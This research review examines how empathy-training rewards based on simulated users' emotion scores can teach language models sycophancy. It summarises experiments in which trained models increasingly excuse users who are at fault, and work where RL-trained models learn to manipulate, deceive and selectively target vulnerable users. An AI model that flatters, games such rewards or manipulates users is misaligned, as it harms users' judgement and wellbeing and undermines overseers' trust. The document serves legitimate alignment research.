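People can easily report their mood before and after a chat, as 20 users did over two rounds of conversation in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026). At the start, nine were calm, seven attentive, three neutral and one surprised. The researchers set up the agent to evoke a range of emotions in the first round, and the most common answers afterwards were attention (five users), sadness (three) and calmness (three). After the second round, which aimed to evoke happiness, the most common answer was happiness.

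The study is small, and its users were mostly calm at the start, so it provides little evidence about comforting people. Its design is still a useful example for a better validation, because the researchers treat the users' own reports as the "ground truth" and judge automatic estimates against them. SAGE's tests instead use one automatic estimate to support another.

Self-reports collected right after a chat would still miss later effects, such as the benefit of unwelcome advice that turns out to be good. The ratings from ESConv's help-seekers have the same limitation.

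A randomised trial could measure both mood after the chat and wellbeing weeks later. Researchers would assign people with a current problem to the untrained model, the RLVER-trained model or a comparison activity, such as writing about the problem. The mood questionnaire that Huang, Lam and colleagues used would suit both measurements because it has versions for current feelings and for feelings over the past week. Participants would fill in the first right after the chat and the second four weeks later.

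If the trained model improved mood after the chat but made no difference four weeks later, its conversations would be pleasant and probably harmless. That would be fine for a companion app whose makers promise nothing more. If participants felt better at first but worse than the other groups after four weeks, the reward would be training the model to do harm. A lasting improvement would be the best evidence yet for RLVER.

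Such a trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small. A single chat is unlikely to have a larger effect than that four weeks later, so it would make sense to let participants use their assigned model throughout the four weeks.

### Testing the score on distressed people

A trial of this kind would show whether the trained model helps, but not whether the simulator's scores are right. For that, researchers would need to compare the scores with people's own ratings of the same replies:

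1. Recruit people with a current problem, and arrange for a trained person to step in if someone is at risk.
2. Have each participant describe the problem and write down what they want from the conversation, without showing this to the supporting model.
3. Let them chat with a randomly chosen model. After each reply, they rate how much it changed their enjoyment of the conversation, from −10 to +10, and separately how distressed they feel.
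4. Build a simulated user from each participant's description and run only the emotion call on the same conversation, one reply at a time.
5. Compare the simulator's changes with the participant's ratings.

Step 4 uses a replay because, if the simulated user had its own conversation, the two conversations would soon diverge. Nobody could then tell whether the scores differed because of the simulator's judgement or because the supporting model had written different replies. Wang and colleagues already used this kind of replay to compare their standard simulated user with the stricter one, so the software should need few changes.

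Stopping to rate every reply could change how people experience the chat. To test this, half of the participants could instead rate the replies afterwards, while rereading the conversation. If the two halves gave similar ratings on average, the interruptions probably did little harm.

The researchers should calculate the agreement within each conversation as well as across all of them. A simulator's scores can have a high overall correlation with people's reactions just because they separate conversations that went well from those that went badly. Training also depends on whether the scores show which reply in a conversation helped, especially with turn-level rewards like EIBench's.

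A variation would test the scores as GRPO uses them. At one point in the chat, the supporting model would write two replies to the same message, and the participant would choose the one they would rather receive. The simulator would score both. Random guessing would match the participant's choice half the time. With 400 participants, the standard error would be at most about 2.5 percentage points, so 60% agreement would be clearly better than guessing. At that level, the simulator would still give the rejected reply the higher score two times out of five, but training might still make slow progress.

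ESConv would allow an easier first test, because it already contains conversations with people who mostly had a current problem, and their ratings of emotional intensity before and after. Researchers could write a profile from the opening messages, run a simulator on the rest and check whether its scores predict the drop in intensity. EIBench's negative emotion score would suit this test better than SAGE's score, since ESConv's help-seekers rated their emotion and not how much they enjoyed the chat. The result would need some caution, because the dataset has been public since 2021, so the simulator model may have seen the conversations in training, and because human supporters wrote all the replies. But if the simulator couldn't predict the ratings even on this dataset, it would be hard to justify using its scores as a reward.

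## When pleasing the simulated user means agreeing with it

Even a simulator that predicted people's reactions perfectly could reward bad replies, because people often enjoy hearing that they are right. RLVER and SAGE include some users who want exactly this. Wang and colleagues list how many scenarios use each hidden intention:

| What the user wants | Training scenarios | Test scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
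| Agreement that they are not at fault | 66 | 11 |
| Sincere praise for specific things they did | 57 | 13 |
| Deep empathy | 64 | 13 |
| Someone who listens | 63 | 12 |
| Analysis of the problems in the situation | 66 | 12 |
| Guidance in reflecting on what happened | 66 | 13 |
| Help to understand other people's reasons | 60 | 11 |
| Advice | 58 | 15 |
| Total | 500 | 100 |

Users who want agreement or praise make up 24.6% of the training scenarios and 24% of the test scenarios. Praise is less worrying, since the user may well have done something that deserves it. The 66 users who want agreement already believe they bear no responsibility and want the supporting model to say so.

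### How agreement earns the reward

Suppose a man shouted at his flatmate about the washing-up and wants to hear that he did nothing wrong. The reward favours uncritical validation through these steps:

1. The language model that writes his story also writes his reaction rules, and it has to base them on the hidden intention. Replies that clear him of blame should raise his mood, and replies that find fault with him should lower it.
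2. He tells the supporting model his side of the argument.
3. The supporting model replies, and the emotion call asks whether the reply fits his hidden intention.
4. "Anyone would have shouted" fits, so the score might rise by eight points. "You were right about the dishes, but the shouting probably scared her" doesn't, so the score might fall by four.
5. The final score becomes the reward, and the update makes the more flattering reply more likely.

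None of these steps checks whether he is blameless. The story may contain facts that show he isn't, but the emotion call has no question about them. The 12-point difference between the two replies comes entirely from what he wants to hear.

### Why a mix of wishes might not help

Exactly half of the training scenarios involve users who want analysis, advice, help reflecting or an explanation of other people's behaviour. Flattery should work less well on these users, which fits Wang and colleagues' argument that a wide range of wishes reduces reward hacking. The case of the illustrator, whose score fell when an RLVER-trained model took her side against her partner, also fits this argument.

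But the supporting model can't see which wish a user has, so the average effect on the reward matters. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, link growing agreement during training to a gap of this kind, where agreeing replies earn more on average than others do. If a share s of users gain g points from agreement and the rest lose l points, agreeing with everyone pays when

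s · g > (1 − s) · l

With s at 24.6%, agreement raises the average reward if the gain is more than about three times the loss. This could easily happen. A user who wants to hear that he is blameless may react strongly to either agreement or disagreement, while a user who wants analysis may lose only a point or two, or none, when the reply takes her side first.

A model could score even higher by working out which users want agreement and agreeing only with them, while giving everyone else honest replies. The same reward could therefore produce a model that flatters a few people or one that flatters everybody a little more.

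### What happens when the share changes

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on RLVER's 500 user profiles, changing only the share of users who want agreement or praise. The shares were 0%, 12%, 24.6% (RLVER's own) and 50%. They trained one model at 12% and three at each of the other shares. A newer model, Qwen3.6, simulated the users.

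In the test, the trained models replied to 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had voted that 500 of the posters were at fault and the other 500 were not. Two language models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, judged whether each reply endorsed the poster. A reply counts as an endorsement if it says that the poster is not in the wrong and names no fault of theirs, so a warm reply that names a fault shouldn't count.

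Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. The models trained without validation-seeking users stayed at 34% to 36%. For every ten-percentage-point increase in these users' share of the training mix, endorsement rose by 3.1 points according to Qwen3.6 and by 4.4 points according to Gemma-4.

This is the best evidence so far on the problem, mainly because the experiment includes the 0% condition. Models trained in that condition also learned to please simulated users, but they didn't become more likely to excuse people. The rise therefore seems to come from what the users in the mix wanted, not from empathy training itself.

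Individual runs vary a lot, though. When posters asked for an honest answer, the rise was 13.4 points in one run at 24.6% and 6.4 in another. In two of the runs at 50%, it was 10.6 and 20.9. The trend is clear over all ten runs, but a developer who trains a single model can't predict its rise from the share of users alone.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues also checked the judges against two human annotators, who labelled 150 replies without knowing which model had written them. On the 132 replies where the annotators agreed, Qwen3.6 matched them 97% of the time and Gemma-4 96%. Of 52 warm replies that also named a fault, each judge mislabelled seven as endorsements.

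### Asking for honesty

Some test prompts added a request to the post. The poster either said they needed someone to tell them they weren't in the wrong, or asked the model to tell them directly if they were. The second request should make it clear what the user wants.

It barely changed the effect of training. The table shows the average rise in endorsement of at-fault posters across the six models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seeking users.

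| What the poster asks | Rise according to Qwen3.6 | Rise according to Gemma-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added request | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| To be told if they are wrong | 11.1 points | 15.0 points |

The request was a weak safeguard even before training. It lowered the untrained model's endorsement of at-fault posters by 3.7 points according to one judge and by less than one point according to the other. Four other wordings of the request gave similar results.

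### More agreement, but no worse judgement

A model might endorse more at-fault posters because it can no longer tell who is at fault. It might also tell them apart as well as before and simply agree more readily. Zhang, Xie and colleagues separate the two explanations with signal-detection theory, a method from psychology for analysing yes-or-no judgements:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

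H is the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses, and F is the share of at-fault posters whom it endorses. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two groups better. A lower criterion, c, means it endorses people more readily, whether or not they are at fault.

The untrained model endorses 61% of posters who are not at fault (H) and 34% of those who are (F), meaning it tells them they did nothing wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. According to Qwen3.6, raising the share of validation-seeking users from zero to 50% lowers c by 0.46 and raises d′ by 0.12. Applied to the untrained model, these changes would raise H to about 79% and F to about 50%, so the gap between the groups would barely change, from 27 points to 29.

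The model still recognises fault about as well as it did before, so training it to do this better would probably not fix the problem. It needs to act on that recognition more often.

### Can the model detect who wants agreement?

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so a spot check of ordinary conversations would probably have missed the problem.

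In that work, the models could see traits that distinguished the vulnerable users, whereas RLVER's users hide what they want. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that the user's goal can be predicted from the opening message with a balanced accuracy of only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their trained models became more lenient with everyone, not just the users who wanted agreement.

The models behaved differently in another set of runs, where Zhang, Xie and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, either in the supporting model's prompt or in the user's first message. These models endorsed at least 96% of the posters who wanted validation, including those at fault. When the stated goal was something else, their endorsement rate for at-fault posters was 5 to 33 points lower than the untrained model's, depending on the run and the judge.

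Single Reddit posts can't fully test whether a model starts leniently with everyone and becomes more honest once it notices that the user wants analysis, because a user gives more hints over eight turns than in one message. But in the training conversations with users who wanted analysis or reflection, the rate of endorsement rose from 71% to 92% as training went on, which suggests that the model did not learn to do this.

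One reason is that the models rarely tried anything else. GRPO can favour a challenging reply only if at least one of the attempts at a scenario contains one. If all four attempts take the user's side, the rewards can't show that a user who wants to reflect would have preferred some criticism.

Real products may fall somewhere between these two conditions. People seldom say they want validation, but a companion app that remembers months of conversations would have far more information about them than an opening message provides. If developers trained such an app on its users' reactions, it might learn to target people in the way Williams and Carroll describe.

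### A separate judge has the same problem

The emotion score comes from the simulated user, so the simulated user's scoring could be at fault. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tried another judge, Qwen3.6, which rated each whole conversation from 1 to 10 without seeing the user's profile or the emotion score. The rating criteria didn't mention agreement.

With this reward, the models trained with 50% validation-seeking users still endorsed more at-fault posters than those trained with none. The difference was 13.1 points for posters who asked for honesty, compared with 17.4 points with the emotion score. The judge wasn't given what the user wanted, but it had the replies in which the user sounded pleased after getting it. Its ratings correlated with the emotion scores at 0.76.

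Hiding the user's messages from the judge might remove more of the effect, but the judge would then have much less evidence of whether the replies had helped.

### The models that others have released

Zhang, Xie and colleagues used a different simulator model than the Tencent group did, so their results might not apply to the original RLVER models. They also tested the released RLVER models on posters who were at fault and asked for honesty. Both PPO models and the GRPO model without thinking endorsed more of these posters than the untrained Qwen2.5-7B did. For that GRPO model, the increase was 3.1 points with Qwen3.6 as the judge and 5.6 with Gemma-4. The GRPO model with thinking left too many replies unfinished for a fair test.

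The GRPO result is smaller than the result of either of the experiment's first two runs with RLVER's own mix. It supports the claim that RLVER makes models more lenient, but not that the change is always large.

Endorsement rose much more in Kardia-R1, another released model for empathetic conversation, going from 30% to 64%. The effect was absent or barely detectable in MINT-4B, which was trained with a different empathy reward. These models differ from their starting models in training data, reward and algorithm, so the comparison can't show that the mix of users caused any of these changes.

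A developer who checked only common benchmarks would have seen little sign of the problem. On SycophancyEval, which tests whether a model changes its answers to suit the user, the trained Qwen models stayed within about four points of the untrained one. On EQBench3, 15 trained models scored between 48 and 58, with no consistent trend by share of validation-seeking users.

The experiment has limits. Most of the trained models started from Qwen2.5-7B, and one model family simulated all the users. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues repeated the 50% condition with Llama-3.1-8B, endorsement rose by 18 to 22 points, but it also rose by six points in one Llama model trained without validation-seeking users. The training conversations were in Chinese and the test posts in English. Reddit's verdicts are votes by strangers who have read one side of a story, so they are a reasonable but uncertain standard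 for fault.

### The model that led the 2025 ranking

GPT-4o-Latest ranked first in SAGE with a score of 79.9, and Wang and colleagues date the version to 26 March 2025. The following month, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) reports that the model validated implausible claims instead of keeping conversations grounded in reality. OpenAI then withdrew the update.

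A model from the same line had just done better than any other at pleasing simulated users. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had scored only 31.8, so OpenAI's changes since then had raised the score by 48 points. Those changes might also have made the model more agreeable, and the April update might have taken them further.

But GPT-4o-Latest, the model in the ranking, is not the one OpenAI withdrew. It may have scored well because it understood users better, and a separate mistake could have spoiled the next update. Agreeing with the 11 test users who want to hear that they are not at fault could have added at most 11 points to its average, and it was 11.7 points ahead of GPT-4.1. It would therefore have led the ranking even if it had scored zero with all 11.

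The general tendency to agree could still have helped GPT-4o-Latest with the other 89 users. Zhang, Ma and colleagues could check this by reporting the average score for each hidden intention. If GPT-4o-Latest gained most of its lead from users who want agreement or praise, the suspicion would be much stronger. If its lead was just as large with users who want analysis, better understanding would be the more likely explanation.

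### Does warmth itself make models agree?

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned models on 1,617 conversations whose replies another model had rewritten to sound warmer. The rewriting model was told to reassure users and validate their feelings while keeping every factual detail the same. The fine-tuned models were less accurate on factual and medical questions and more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

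Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that warmth was not the main cause. Fine-tuning on almost any new set of conversations can weaken abilities that those conversations don't exercise. To separate this effect from tone, they trained models on 15,870 conversations, either with the original replies or with warm ones. They also made two versions of a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. Every reply was warm in one version, while the tone in the other depended on the task, for example direct for mathematics, firm for questions that invited sycophancy and warm for emotional support.

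One of their tests, MASK, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief. Higher scores mean more honesty.

| Model | Before training | General data, original tone | General data, warm | Task data, warm | Task data, varied tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 34 | 42 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 63 | 65 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 42 | 57 | 55 | 62 |

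With the general data, the warm models were more honest than those trained on the original replies, so warmth can't explain the losses there. This is a good objection to the earlier study, which needed such a comparison. But with the task data, the warm models in all three families were less honest than the ones with a varied tone, so warmth seems to do some harm when a model applies it to everything. These results fit the paper's title less well than its advice to match the tone to the task.

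The varied tone also reduced sycophancy slightly. Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers more than doubled, from 3.7% to 9.6%, but over 90% of its answers were still sycophantic.

Neither study uses an emotion score as a reward, so they are only indirect evidence about RLVER. The models that Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained without validation-seeking users are more direct evidence, and they suggest that a model can learn to please people without excusing them more often. *SycoEval-EM* also supports this. In its simulated emergency-care conversations, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 and Grok-3-mini were instructed to be empathetic but still followed medical guidelines every time patients pressured them. The researchers didn't measure how empathetic the two models were.

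A user's distress can also make a model more agreeable without any special training. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compares how six commercial models respond to premature decisions when the user sounds neutral and when the user sounds distressed, keeping the key details of each decision the same. The average endorsement score, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 27.9 for neutral users and 41.8 for distressed ones. With distress, Gemini Pro's score rose by 25.2 points, while Claude Opus's fell by 2.2, though not significantly.

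This matters for RLVER because its simulated users bring a problem to the conversation and often sound upset. If the starting model already agrees more readily with upset people, it will produce many agreeing replies in training, and the reward can then reinforce them.

### People like it too

Real users, like simulated ones, can favor a model that agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people got advice about conflicts with others from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those with the sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict, but they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

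The sycophantic model's replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. This may explain part of the effect, though the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

This finding is more troubling for emotion scores than a badly calibrated simulator would be. If people enjoy uncritical validation, a simulator that raises its score for it is predicting them correctly. Participants' ratings of each reply would then confirm the score, and a better simulator would more accurately teach a model to flatter. The harm would appear only in what people did afterwards, such as whether they apologised to the flatmate, or in their wellbeing weeks later.

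The experiments measured what people intended to do, and people who intend to repair a conflict don't always apologize. Still, the ratings and the intentions moved in opposite directions, which is enough to show that users' approval can't be the only measure of good support.

### Practising how to say no

EIBench's defence scenarios train a skill that RLVER mostly leaves out, which is keeping a boundary while easing the user's frustration.

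Zhu, Huang and colleagues found that none of the 15 models on their original leaderboard managed this on average. The table compares six of them, with Qwen3-Max simulating the users. A score of zero means the conversation left the user's state unchanged.

| Model | Support | Defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | +45.7 | −2.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +39.3 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +49.0 | −9.5 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | +56.5 | −14.6 |
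| Grok-4.20-Reasoning | +40.9 | −19.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −43.3 | −21.4 |

Claude-Sonnet-4.6 had the highest support score of all 15 models but did worse at defence than most of them, which suggests that comforting people and refusing them kindly are different skills.

The negative scores don't mean that the models gave in. When Zhu, Huang and colleagues read some of the conversations, they found that some models kept rigidly to the boundary, with little comfort or explanation, while others wrote long, polite replies without addressing the user's concern.

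In one example, a customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, past the policy's 14-day limit, and threatens to leave bad reviews. The untrained Qwen3-8B repeats the rule in nearly the same words each time. The conversation ends with negative emotion at 91 and the relationship at 8, for a score of −0.81. After training, the model asks what stopped working, learns that a feature is missing, and offers to log a request for a fix and to credit the customer for the wasted time. Negative emotion ends at 52 and the relationship at 58, for a score of +0.38.

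The trained model's replies are clearly better, but the reward formula has no term for whether the model kept the boundary. A full refund might have pleased the customer even more. Zhu, Huang and colleagues regard the credit as consistent with the policy, but the reward would have been the same if the model had no authority to offer it.

Another defence scenario resembles RLVER's blameless users more closely. Lin is angry about remarks that Sam, a mutual friend, made at a dinner. She wants her friend Wei to agree that Sam was out of line and to drop Sam from their weekend plan. The supporting model plays Wei, who knows about the dinner only from Lin. Wei also knows that Sam's mother is in hospital but has promised not to tell anyone. A good reply would comfort Lin without condemning Sam.

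The simulator model gets Lin's profile, which gives her the goal of getting Wei to take sides. It doesn't get Wei's profile, which includes good reasons not to. Lin's rules stop her from softening in the first three or four turns, which makes quick flattery less effective. After that, giving in could well be the easiest way to raise the score. Zhu, Huang and colleagues don't report how often their trained models gave in.

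Another model could close this gap by reading the supporting model's profile after each conversation and deciding whether it had stayed within its limits. If it hadn't, the program would cap the reward at zero, however happy the user was. A question like "Did Wei agree to drop Sam from the plan?" is also much easier to answer consistently than how many points Lin's mood should rise.

### Changing the reward or the users

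The other remedies mostly add a penalty to the reward. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes one that discourages a model from mirroring the user's emotions:

reward = helpfulness − λ · max(0, similarity − τ)

The similarity compares the emotional tone of the user's message with that of the reply. The paper proposes values of 0.1 for λ and 0.3 for τ as a theoretical baseline, not as the result of an experiment. With these values, a reply with a similarity of 0.8 would lose 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 0.05, which equals five points of RLVER's emotion score.

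The penalty is also poorly suited to this problem because it targets tone rather than agreement. "Cheer up, you did nothing wrong!" differs in tone from a miserable message, so it might escape the penalty entirely, while a sad but honest reply could lose points. PERM's "bystander" grade, which lowers the reward for excessive flattery, comes closer to what is needed, but it is still a language model's judgment of one reply. A check on factual reliability, like the one in *EmoLLM*, would catch false medical claims but not a one-sided view of a quarrel.

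Zhang, Xie and colleagues also tried penalising endorsement. When the penalty applied only to users who wanted analysis or reflection, endorsement fell in one run and rose in another. In a third, it fell on data like the training data but rose by 9.5 points for Reddit posters who asked for honesty. They also tried a penalty that depended on whether the user was at fault. Training collapsed with the first version. The second version removed the excess endorsement in one run, removed part of it in another and had no effect in a third, but it preserved deserved validation better than a penalty on all endorsement did. They don't recommend any of these penalties as a fix, which seems right given how much the results depend on chance.

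Williams and Carroll caution against relying on further safety training, or on a model that filters out bad replies during training, to prevent manipulation.

There is better evidence for changing the mix of users, since endorsement stayed at its original level when no users in the mix sought validation. But simply removing users who seek validation would have a drawback. Some people who want to hear that they are not at fault really aren't, such as someone who blames herself for a colleague's mistake, and a supporting model should learn to reassure them.

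It may be better to keep the simulated users who want agreement and add others who reward justified disagreement, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest but haven't tested. The story generator could also decide in advance whether the user is at fault and make sure the relevant facts come up in the conversation. Agreement would be justified for half of the users who want it. Nobody can check how an invented person feels, but the generator can record facts such as who broke a plate, so at least this part of the reward would have a known correct answer.
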